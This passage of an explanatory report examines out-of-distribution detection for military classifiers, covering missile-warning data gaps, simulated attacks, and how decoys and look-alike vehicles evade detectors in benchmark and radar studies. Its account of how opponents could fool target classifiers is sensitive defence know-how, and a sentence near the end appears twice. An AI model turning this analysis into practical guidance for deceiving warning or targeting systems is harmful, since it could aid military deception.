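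Li and colleagues measured output-based scores by FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Averaged over 14 networks and the three unfamiliar sets, FPR@95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for energy and two similar scores. A monitor set to accept nearly all routine images would therefore have accepted well over half of the unfamiliar ones on average.

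Some of these errors are real-photograph examples of the case in the third row of the worked table. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects with valid labels, so confidence is low even though the picture is familiar. When the team tested only those pictures against the new object classes, the AUROC was about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with close-ups of striped surfaces. The networks labelled these about as confidently as ordinary images, and every output-based score did no better than chance on them.

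### Attempts at repair

Li and colleagues found that adding a feature-based score to an output-based one improved detection on textures for some networks but gave no clear gain on the other two sets. If a new class has the same features as a known one, it also gets the same raw scores, because the classifier computes them from the features.

They argue against ensembles because disagreement between networks reflects what the training data leaves uncertain, so it shrinks as developers collect more data. With unlimited familiar data the disagreement would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. To test this, they trained a final layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single network with no such estimate. The experiment covers only the last layer and uses an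 approximate method, so it supports the argument but doesn't show how well a full ensemble would work with a realistic amount of data. Missile launches are also rare enough that a warning classifier's training data may be far from that limit.

Outlier exposure, which dates from 2018, changes the training. Developers add a collection of unrelated images and train the classifier to give them equal shares for every class:

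loss = error on familiar images + α × (distance from equal shares on the outliers)

The constant α sets how much weight the outliers get. In the team's experiment, this method improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also cut the classifier's accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than ten percentage points. If the same holds for missile warning, that is a poor exchange, because the classifier would become better at flagging a pipeline fire as unfamiliar but worse at recognising a known missile through unusual cloud.

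A small experiment shows how narrow the benefit of an added "unknown" class can be. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class, recognised bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups. It failed to recognise hamsters and mice as unknown because they are closer to porcupines than to anything in the unknown class.

The objection to generative models is mathematical. A user wants the probability that an input is OOD given its content. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. The paper illustrates this with inputs that are single numbers instead of images. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A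 very bad model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because it rates inputs as less familiar the further right they lie. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the bad model would score 0.08. So a better description of the familiar data need not make a better detector, and the best choice depends on where the unknown inputs lie. The same conflict appeared in the paper's tests on features from an image network, where making the density model fit the familiar data less well steadily improved detection.

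Larger networks trained on more varied data helped. On the new object classes, the FPR@95 of maximum softmax probability fell from 77% for a standard network, ResNet-50, to 56% for the largest network in the comparison, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. Even with that network, the oracle's error was above 5%.

### How far the replies go

Li and colleagues concede that broad pre-training is useful, because a network trained on many kinds of object learns features that can distinguish more new classes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pre-trained systems, reports similar gains in language, where developers fine-tune an extensively pre-trained model on the familiar data.

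Some of the apparent gain may come from networks that were already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection improved sharply for those whose pre-training included the larger version of ImageNet, from which the researchers had drawn the new object classes. Engineers building a missile-warning classifier would also struggle to replicate this pre-training, since the internet holds billions of photographs but presumably very few frames from infrared warning satellites.

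A second reply is that a score can be useful even if it measures the wrong thing. In the study by Balachandran, a Mahalanobis detector found four held-out document types with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, although each resembled the types in the training data. The reply is weaker for another class in the same study, messages from an online forum about Macintosh hardware. Every detector without labelled examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on this class, while the reader with examples reached 0.88. An engineer could not have known from the training data which result to expect.

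Even these numbers depend on keeping the data labelled "unfamiliar" out of the training set. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326 on one document type, far worse than guessing, because the classifier had trained on that supposedly unfamiliar type and the detector had correctly treated it as familiar. After he deleted the type from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

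Newer methods try to extract more from the classifier. *Catalyst* (2026) uses information beyond the usual pooled summary of features and reports consistent gains over recent competitors in its own tests. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) observes that post-hoc detectors now do very well on far-OOD inputs but worse on near-OOD ones, and attributes the gap to close look-alikes activating nearly the same features as the class they resemble. It proposes adding a signal based on variation *within* each class to an existing detector, because a single score usually forces a trade-off between near-OOD and far-OOD performance. Both methods are still open to the basic objection that they rely on features a classifier learned for another purpose. Separate evidence is needed on how detectors handle look-alikes in military imagery.

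### How training changes the detector

Even a well-chosen detector may stop working when developers retrain the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolated this effect by running 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the same ImageNet images but with different methods. The detectors were tested on eight sets of unfamiliar images, which ranged from close look-alikes to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns.

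In this study, detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. Above that, it declined slightly on average (a rank correlation of −0.08), but the decline was marked for some detectors and negligible for others. Several methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, also squeeze the features and the highest raw scores into a narrower range, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

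The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Only the type of unfamiliar image explained more, at 34%. Detectors that clip or rescale unusually strong features often did best on the original ResNet-50, probably because researchers had developed them on it. Several lost much of their advantage elsewhere. Testing a detector on one version of a warning classifier is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on the next version, even if the new version is more accurate and the detector's code has not changed.

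The same experiment helps separate novelty from error. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each of three detectors distinguished the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones on familiar images. They also measured how well each distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones the classifier had got right, and from familiar ones it had got wrong. GRAM, a method from 2020, compares correlations among features at many layers with those in the training data.

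| AUROC for separating | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from right ones, familiar images only | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar images from familiar ones classified correctly | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar images from familiar ones classified wrongly | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

GRAM comes close to a pure novelty detector. It separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier had labeled the familiar ones correctly, and it was useless for predicting errors. Maximum softmax probability is largely an error detector that also reacts to many unfamiliar images. The figures of about 0.9 are averages that include easy cases such as handwritten digits, so they overstate how well detection works on close look-alikes.

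For classifiers with heavily customised training, the study recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM, because their results vary less across training methods. All 56 networks share one design, though a smaller check on a newer type of network agreed with the main findings.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier try to choose a detector by measuring the classifier itself. They use eight measurements of how tightly the training features cluster around their class centres and how those centres line up with the classifier's final weights to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors, without needing unfamiliar examples for that classifier. When they built the predictor on one type of network and applied it to another, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was, on average, 55% to 80% smaller than the gap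 for the strongest single fixed choice. This is a promising way to avoid a bad match, but it cannot help where every available detector is poor.

### What the mathematics rules out

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in general, enough familiar data and a clever enough algorithm cannot produce a detector that works on every kind of unfamiliar data. The paper defines OOD detection as learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in a chosen family as the examples accumulate. The algorithm must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

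If those combinations include every possible one, no algorithm succeeds for any family that offers more than one way to divide familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same input could come from either source. Suppose one infrared trace appears in 1% of familiar events and 50% of novel ones. If half of all events are novel, a detector should flag the trace. If one event in a thousand is novel, familiar events produce the trace about 20 times as often as novel ones do, so the detector should accept it. The training data contain no novel events, so they don't show how common such events are or how often they produce this trace.

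Fang and colleagues also prove that out-of-distribution detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because the familiar examples still do not show where the familiar region ends. This result applies to families of detectors that are simple enough for ordinary learning to succeed, can flag any given input, and have no upper limit on how many different inputs they may accept.

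The same paper also proves that detection is learnable in some restricted settings, including image tasks in which the unfamiliar pictures differ clearly in both subject and style. That agrees with the good experimental results on far-OOD inputs. For a standard type of neural network, and with no overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet that condition, but a 32-by-32 image with 256 shades of grey can take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ forms, so a guarantee that holds only as data accumulate gives little practical assurance.

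An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reaches similar conclusions when the goal is a good AUROC, so the problem is not limited to choosing a threshold. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several negative results positive by relaxing the definition of learnability. Roughly, it lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case instead of requiring one amount to suffice for all. But an engineer who does not know which case applies may then be unable to tell when there is enough data.

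A detector can still be useful against a particular unfamiliar input, but a supplier who promises to catch *any* unfamiliar input is promising too much. A credible claim has to state the kinds of novelty it covers. For a warning or targeting classifier, a sensible starting point would be maximum softmax probability to catch doubtful answers and a nearest-neighbour score to catch novelty. Engineers should test both on the exact version of the classifier that will enter service.

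| Method | What it needs | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The classifier's raw scores | Inputs that fit two or more classes; many ordinary errors | Misses novel inputs that get a confident label; flags familiar but ambiguous ones |
| Energy | The classifier's raw scores | Inputs with weak support for every class | Misses novel inputs with strong support for a known class |
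| Mahalanobis distance | Features, class centres and a covariance matrix from the training data | Inputs whose features lie far from every class | Misses new classes that share a known class's features; sensitive to how the features are scaled |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored features of the training examples | Inputs far from any group of examples, whatever the group's shape | Misses new classes that share a known class's features; may flag rare but familiar types |
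| Deep ensemble | Several trained networks, all run on every input | Inputs on which the networks disagree | Misses novel inputs that all the networks misread in the same way |
| Density or generative model | A separate model of the training inputs | Some large changes in the raw data | Can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones |
| Outlier exposure or an "unknown" class | Examples of unfamiliar inputs, and retraining | New inputs that resemble those examples | Misses other kinds of novelty; outlier exposure can reduce accuracy under covariate shift |

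## Why a real nuclear attack would be unfamiliar to a warning classifier

No large nuclear missile attack has ever occurred, so engineers have no recordings of one for training a missile-warning classifier or testing its out-of-distribution detector. They have data from test launches, space launches, missile fire in regional wars, and simulations. A supplier can list the kinds of novelty the detector covers, but cannot offer direct evidence that it covers the most important kind, a large nuclear attack.

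In a public debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), Paul Scharre argued that AI systems adapt very badly to situations outside their training data, so people should expect them to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led a Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, was especially worried that operators would come to trust a warning system because it predicted well in peacetime, and that it would then fail in a crisis.

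Missing data alone cannot support a conclusion that strong, because classifiers often do cope with unfamiliar inputs. A more careful version of the argument is:

1. Tests show how well a learned classifier works only on inputs similar to those in the tests.
2. The available recordings include no large nuclear attack.
3. Such an attack would produce inputs unlike those recordings.
4. Therefore, existing tests do not show how well the classifier would work during such an attack.

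The classifier may or may not succeed in a real attack. That depends partly on how much the inputs would differ from its training data, which varies between a single rocket plume, the trajectory of one missile, and the attack as a whole.

### Plume, trajectory and attack

A classifier that examines one plume at a time probably has plenty of training data. The first Defense Support Program satellite went into orbit in 1970, and the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. The programme warned of missile and space launches, including Iraqi missiles in 1991 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Its infrared sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which are useful examples of heat sources other than missiles. A missile's engines burn in much the same way in a test as in a war, so an attack with a well-tested type would produce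 mostly familiar plumes.

Gaps remain at this level. A missile type may have flown only a few times, or never in view of a suitable satellite. The Space Force is also preparing to field a new generation of warning satellites, and recordings from the retired ones will not look quite like the new data, even when the missile is the same.

Recordings of trajectories are patchier. Countries usually test long-range missiles along a few established routes. The United States, for example, launches unarmed Minuteman III missiles from Vandenberg in California. No one has recorded a missile flying from a Russian silo to an American city. Software can still use equations to calculate an ordinary ballistic missile's path after its engines stop, without any examples of that route, because the path then depends mainly on gravity, air resistance, and the missile's position and velocity when the engines stopped.

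Hypersonic glide vehicles make those calculations much less useful. A rocket launches the vehicle, so the plume may be familiar, but the vehicle then separates and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. Its speed and direction at burnout no longer determine where it will land. The 2026 war with Iran probably added little data on such flights. TRT World's *A numbers game in the sky* explains that Iran's newer missiles could manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound as they came down but were not true glide vehicles.

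SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Pentagon is looking at advanced AI for tracking hypersonic missiles. Learned software may therefore be most attractive for the trajectories that developers have the fewest examples of.

There are no real examples of a full nuclear missile attack. Hundreds of intercontinental missiles might rise within minutes from several missile fields and from submarines, far more than staff at Buckley see in an uneventful shift. Glide vehicles would add to the confusion, because operators could count them at launch without knowing which country or targets they threatened. They also fly lower than ballistic warheads, so ground radars detect them later. The German research institute bidt, in *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, lists shorter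 warning times from hypersonic missiles among the reasons for giving AI more of the work.

Nobody knows the timing or political setting of an attack either, and specialists emphasise different possibilities. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers nuclear war much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin without one. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* criticises American warning practice for assuming a slow build-up and not training operators for a surprise first strike. A developer who wanted examples of both kinds of attack would have to invent them.

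An infrared classifier receives no information about politics, so the political setting cannot directly make its input unfamiliar. It can do so for a system that also takes in intelligence reports, like the engine the Defense Innovation Unit wants to buy. War can also change the sensor data. Novelly (2026) reports in *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* that key radars came under attack during the war with Iran. Combs (2026) reports in *No one can hear you screen* that the head of US Space Command described persistent jamming of satellite communications and GPS. If a nuclear attack followed such a war, the classifier might have to assess it with one radar missing and another giving intermittent data. Many missiles rising from one field could also put overlapping plumes in the same frame, so even the plumes might be less familiar than single test launches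 suggest.

### The dilemma of flagging a real attack

Whether a detector would flag an attack depends partly on what counts as one input. Suppose a classifier examines each plume separately and an enemy launches 300 missiles of a well-known type. The detector may correctly accept all 300 plumes as familiar and raise no flag, although nobody has seen 300 such launches at once. A classifier that combines data from every sensor would receive the attack as a single, very unusual input.

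The table shows the possible results for that second kind of classifier, assuming a monitor withholds any answer the detector flags. The fault in the lower row is a sensor or computer error that produces false signs of a mass launch.

| | Detector flags the input | Detector accepts the input |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The monitor withholds the classifier's answer when leaders most need it | Operators receive an answer with a confidence figure that no test on a real attack supports |
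| Unprecedented fault | The monitor may stop a false report of attack | Operators may receive a confident false report of attack |

Adjusting the detector's threshold trades one kind of error for another. A stricter detector is more likely to stop a false report, but also more likely to take the classifier out of use during a real attack.

An unsupported confidence figure could influence a decision to launch nuclear weapons. According to a War on the Rocks article on modernising nuclear command, the president has the option to launch under attack, before enemy warheads land, when sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". That judgement is not the same as a softmax share, but if staff relied on the classifier's 94% to make it, they would be treating a figure from ordinary launches as evidence about an attack.

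The flag also gives little help in deciding which row of the table applies. By Bayes' rule,

odds of fault to attack after a flag = odds before the flag × P(flag | fault) / P(flag | attack)

Suppose that unprecedented faults are 1,000 times as common as unprecedented attacks, and that the detector flags 90% of each. Because it flags both at the same rate, the odds after a flag are still 1,000 to one in favor of a fault. Operators can infer from the flag that something unusual is happening, but they need other evidence to distinguish a fault from an attack. Even then, the answer may be both, because an enemy strike on a radar also causes a real fault.

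### Simulated attacks as training data

Engineers could try to escape the dilemma by simulating thousands of attacks, adding them to the training data and retraining both the classifier and its detector, so that a real attack would be familiar. This is the most natural reply to Scharre, and it is a good one for plumes and ballistic trajectories, because engineers understand the physics well, can vary the weather and viewing angle, and can check the simulations against real tests.

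In *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2023) grants for the sake of argument that synthetic data could overcome the shortage of launch examples and produce a classifier with good accuracy. But because the classifier's decisions are statistical, he argues, it could still make errors, and even a very rare one could be catastrophic in nuclear warning. That is true, though it applies to any fallible source of warning, including people. The origin of the simulated attacks is a more specific difficulty.

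Physics can show how a given missile would look from a given satellite, but not how many missiles an enemy would launch, from where, in what order or after what provocation. Someone has to choose those details for a simulated attack, and the choices depend on what that person believes about the enemy.

War games are one likely source of such choices. Falcone (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, expects developers to rely on them because real data on nuclear crises are so limited. He identifies three ways in which they could mislead a learned system:

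- Players may decide differently when no lives depend on the result.
- The "red team", which plays the enemy, may not know how that enemy thinks, or may not be free to act on what it knows.
- Someone else usually plays the president. Falcone cites an analysis in which players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 war games, so a system trained on such games might learn to expect nuclear use too often.

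His example of a constrained red team is Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise about a war in the Middle East. Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, who led the enemy side, devastated the American force with unconventional tactics that critics called irrational. The organisers restarted the game and scripted most of the second round to ensure an American win. A classifier trained only on the second round would have learned from an enemy that fought as the organisers wished.

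Falcone is mostly concerned with systems that advise on decisions, and a warning classifier needs sensor data rather than a record of players' moves. But the same problem applies to simulated sensor data, because a simulator has to start from a scenario. Suppose the scenario writers assume that no enemy would attack with fewer than 100 missiles, since a smaller strike would leave too many American weapons intact. Their simulated attacks might range from 100 missiles to 2,000. A real attack with eight missiles, aimed at the government and its communications, would fall outside that range. The classifier might call it a test or a space launch, and any out-of-distribution flag would mean only that the enemy had not behaved as the scenario writers expected.

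People make the same assumption. As bidt recounts, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a computer's report of five American missiles in 1983 partly because he thought a real attack would be larger. He was right to doubt it, but that does not prove that a real attack must be large.

If every attack in the training data is simulated and every quiet period is a real recording, a classifier can score perfectly by learning to recognise simulated data. It might then label a real attack as quiet because the sensor noise matches the quiet recordings. Developers can reduce this risk by inserting simulated launches into real recordings and by simulating quiet periods, but they still cannot check the result against a real attack.

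An accurate simulation creates a different danger, because a warning system could mistake it for a real attack. In November 1979, a training tape somehow got into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have made the same mistake, since a realistic tape supplies the sensor data that a real attack would produce. A novelty detector trained on similar simulations, so that it would recognize real attacks, would probably not have flagged the tape either.

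### Familiar parts, recent salvos and narrow tasks

Another reply is that an attack consists of many launches, and a classifier that recognises one launch can recognise 300. This is largely right when the missiles are of known types and the sensors are working. The argument is weaker when the classifier's errors have a shared cause.

Suppose tests show that a classifier detects 95% of single launches. If its misses are independent, then in an attack with 300 missiles it will detect about 285, and almost never fewer than 270. If instead it misses launches only under a type of high cloud that is present 5% of the time and covers the whole launch area, it will detect all 300 missiles in 95% of attacks and none in the other 5%. Tests on single launches can't distinguish these two cases, because the detection rate would be 95% in both.

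False reports can also share a cause, since a computer fault can generate ten false launches as easily as one. If a classifier wrongly reports a launch for one harmless heat source in 1,000, the chance that it wrongly reports ten out of ten is 10⁻³⁰ only if the errors are independent. To learn about shared errors, engineers need data on many simultaneous launches.

Recent wars have provided some examples of real missile attacks. The Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026) estimates that Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024 and 180 to 200 that October. It counts 550 to 570 over 12 days in June 2025, and more than 1,400 between 28 February and 8 April 2026. American sensors observed at least some of this fire. Combs quotes the head of Space Command as saying that the United States can detect such launches and share the information in real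 time.

These recordings are probably the best real data on mass launches that developers have had. However, The Long War Journal lists no intercontinental-range missiles, and the salvos were smaller than the totals suggest. *Iran's barrage was supposed to wreak havoc in Mideast* (Hilotin) gives early wartime counts of 350 ballistic missiles on the first day of the 2026 campaign, 175 on the second and 40 by the fifth. TRT World puts the first salvo at roughly 30 missiles, with a second wave 18 minutes later. Its estimates of 750 to 1,100 missiles in about 54 waves imply an average of only 14 to 20 per wave. The figures are uncertain, but they suggest the classifier would still have to extrapolate from tens of missiles at a time to hundreds.

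Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of extrapolation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* To find out whether a learned weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data, they trained several versions of one model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and others were trained without Category 3 to 5 storms, either worldwide or in one ocean region. The test storms were all Category 5, the strongest class, and dated from 2018 to 2023.

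The version trained without strong storms from anywhere could not forecast them accurately, but it forecast the world's weather overall about as well as the other versions, so its overall score did not reveal the failure. Sun and colleagues found more promising results when the model was trained on strong storms in one region and had to forecast them in another. If missile warning works the same way, training on Iranian salvos might help a classifier recognise a salvo of similar size from another country, but would help little with a much larger one. The comparison is only suggestive, because forecasting how a storm develops is a different task from classifying launches.

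Perhaps the best reply is to give the classifier a narrower task. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued against Scharre in the debate, wanted computers to handle pattern recognition, classification and flight paths. An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so faster processing could leave leaders more time to decide. A classifier that only detects rocket plumes can be trained on decades of real launches instead of an imagined war. Tamburrini objects that people would have to check its results carefully, which could use up the time it saved.

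Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses of AI partly support Mineiro. They include a clear way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the ability to separate the AI from the rest of the system, enough time for human review, and low stakes. Plume classification can meet the first two, but time for review is short and the stakes are extremely high.

Restricting the task also means that a person or another program must judge the attack as a whole, by deciding what 300 plume reports mean together. SIPRI describes today's early-warning systems as rule-based programs that identify launches and trajectories and pass the results to human operators for validation. Some experts expect nuclear-armed states to keep this arrangement. Engineers can read such rules and see what they assume. But the people who write the rules have never seen a nuclear attack either, and the rules need continual updating for new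 situations.

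## Decoys, look-alikes and deliberate deception

Most of the unfamiliar inputs described so far arise by accident, as when a pipeline burns or snow covers a tank. In war, an opponent chooses some of the inputs and usually has good reason to make them resemble the training data. A missile launcher that looks like a truck may escape attack, and an inflatable tank that looks real may draw fire or mislead the enemy about where an army is. Both tricks fail if the object looks strange. Deliberate deception therefore tends to produce near-OOD inputs, the close look-alikes that detectors often miss.

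Because opponents choose which decoys to use, a detector's worst test result can also matter more than its average. Suppose a detector flags 99% of one type of dummy vehicle, 90% of a second and 20% of a third. If the three types turn up equally often, it will flag about 70% overall. But an opponent who learns which type works best will build only the third, and the detector will then flag 20%. Opponents seldom have a copy of the detector, so they may not know which type works best, but they can judge by eye or with their own sensors how closely a dummy resembles the real vehicle.

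### Benchmark results for look-alikes

The standard public benchmark is OpenOOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used it to compare about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. For classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories in the larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD group contains nature photographs, close-ups of textures and a varied set of other pictures. The table gives AUROCs for a standard ResNet-50. ASH, the strongest post-hoc method in both columns, simplifies the classifier's features before computing a score.

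| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Nearest-neighbour scoring detected far-OOD images better than maximum softmax probability did, but it was worse on near-OOD images. If engineers combine the two, the nearest-neighbour score will probably help mainly with inputs that are clearly unlike the training data.

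Part of the gap between the columns comes from how the test sets were sorted. Because it is hard to say which new classes are close to ImageNet's 1,000 varied ones, Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult detectors found them. They sorted two benchmarks of small images by content instead, and there the gap was much less regular. For maximum softmax probability, the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs were 0.880 and 0.907 on one benchmark, and 0.803 and 0.778 on the other, where the supposedly closer images were slightly easier to detect. An engineer therefore cannot judge from its class name alone how hard a look-alike will be to detect.

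Newer methods have made more progress on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on a network trained to match images with text. The detector compares each image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other words, which it expands during use by learning from images that seem unfamiliar. The paper reports an FPR@95 of 13.0% on OpenOOD's far-OOD group, compared with 23.7% for an earlier method with a fixed list. On near-OOD images, the figure fell only from 69.5% to 57.9%. The near-OOD AUROC was 0.827, barely above the 0.822 that Zhang and colleagues obtained in 2023 by combining ASH with a different way of training a ResNet-50.

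An opponent's look-alikes may be even harder to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides a test using objects that had already fooled people, as a good decoy must. It draws on labelling mistakes in ImageNet's validation images. Each picture had passed a human check when researchers compiled ImageNet, but it showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Two annotators examined each candidate with the help of reverse image searches and descriptions from a language model, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They kept 655 pictures, from 522 classes.

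The next table shows the lowest FPR@95 among 21 detectors for each test set. The results are for one strong classifier, which is 91.5% accurate on the familiar classes.

| Unfamiliar images | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Look-alikes from ImageNet's own mistakes | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic, because operators in the field could not pick the best detector for each kind of novelty after seeing the results. The classifier's earlier training may also have included many of the SSB-hard classes. Even so, the classifier accepted almost two-thirds of the closest look-alikes. The other seven classifiers in the comparison did slightly better at most, and a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%.

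Knowing the look-alikes in advance made a large difference. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight networks that match images with text, giving each one different lists of words for things outside the known classes. On average, the networks accepted 74.6% of the look-alikes with words from a general dictionary, 58.6% with a list of close relatives of each known class written by a language model, and 13.8% with the true names of the objects in the test. Intelligence about a particular decoy might therefore help a great deal if the network's features can represent the difference between the decoy and the real target, but it would not help with a decoy that nobody had heard of.

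### Radar images of military vehicles

For more than 25 years, the main public test for recognising military vehicles has been MSTAR, a set of images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground by day or night and in any weather. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) lists MSTAR's ten classes: four armoured personnel carriers, two tanks, an artillery vehicle, an air-defence gun, a truck and a bulldozer. The radar viewed the vehicles from all sides at a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

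Inkawhich (2023), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, ran the most direct test of look-alikes in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. He wanted a classifier that could learn from very few labelled images, so he first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them of ships and none of MSTAR vehicles. He then picked seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types at random as the known classes, trained a small classifier on up to 25 images of each, and treated the other three types as unfamiliar. He averaged the results over 250 runs with different random choices.

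The detector was a version of maximum softmax probability, and the classifier was trained with outlier exposure, using the ship-heavy collection as outliers. With 25 images per class, the AUROC was 0.840 for the three held-out vehicle types, between 0.872 and 0.973 for simulated radar images of other vehicles, 0.958 for handwritten digits and 0.995 for random noise.

Outlier exposure mostly helped with easy cases such as noise. Without it, the AUROC for noise was only 0.213, so the classifier was usually more confident about noise than about real vehicles. For the held-out types, the AUROC was already 0.817, and outlier exposure raised it by little more than 0.02. More examples of the known vehicles helped far more with held-out types. With outlier exposure, the AUROC for these types rose from 0.560 with one image per class to 0.672 with five and 0.840 with 25, while the figure for noise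 was above 0.98 throughout. This makes sense, because a classifier has to learn the appearance of a T-72 tank fairly well before it can distinguish it from a slightly different vehicle.

Inkawhich also trained the classifier on images taken at 17 degrees above the horizon and tested it on known vehicles seen from 30 degrees. Their scores overlapped heavily with those of the held-out types. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the held-out types would also reject most of the known vehicles at 30 degrees, and a looser one would accept many of both. If an aircraft flew a steeper approach than usual, its classifier could therefore flag a familiar tank the same way it would flag an unfamiliar enemy vehicle.

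Even the 0.840 may not measure knowledge of vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on what was left. The network still identified the right vehicle type 73.3% of the time, against 10% by chance, because the ground around each type differs in ways a network can learn. A detector tested on held-out MSTAR types may therefore be responding partly to unfamiliar ground, a cue it would not have with an opponent's dummy tank placed where a real one would stand.

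The newer ATRNet-STAR set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, has the same weakness. With the vehicle removed from the images, Shaya's network still reached 63.3% accuracy, against 2.5% by chance. When he trained it on simple scenes and tested it on cluttered ones, accuracy on whole images fell to 22.8%, and showing the network only the vehicle raised it to 30.8%. An opponent might therefore mislead such a classifier by parking an undisguised vehicle in a place unlike those in the training images.

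Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a nearest-neighbour detector. The team, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 copies of a classifier on simulated images of the MSTAR vehicles with heavy random noise added. They examined four copies closely and set the detector to flag about 1% of inputs like the training data. The detector flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, but also 16% to 32% of the real MSTAR images, which the team had designed the classifier to handle.

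It also flagged between 16% and 32% of the real MSTAR images, which the team had designed the classifier to handle.

Most of those flags were unnecessary, since the four copies correctly classified 52% to 78% of the real images that the detector flagged, compared with 76% to 92% of those it accepted. At the steeper 30-degree angle, the detector flagged 82% to 96% of images, and the copy with the most flags was also the most accurate, at 81%. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this detector is a poor indicator of whether a classifier still works. They held out no vehicle types, so the study does not measure how well the detector finds look-alikes, but it does show how many false alarms a commander might have to accept when searching for them.

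Shaya shows what can happen without a detector. He trained a network on images of 40 vehicle types seen from 15 degrees, and added images from 60 degrees for only 30 of them. When tested at 60 degrees, the network recognised 9.0% of images of the other ten types and labelled 89.5% as one of the 30. When no type had training images from 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding them for most types made the network worse at recognising the rest. It had apparently learned to treat the steep angle as a sign of the 30 types. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, though he reports no confidence scores.

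| Study | Known classes | Unfamiliar inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich | Seven MSTAR types | The other three types | AUROC 0.840 |
| Inkawhich | Seven MSTAR types | Random noise | AUROC 0.995 |
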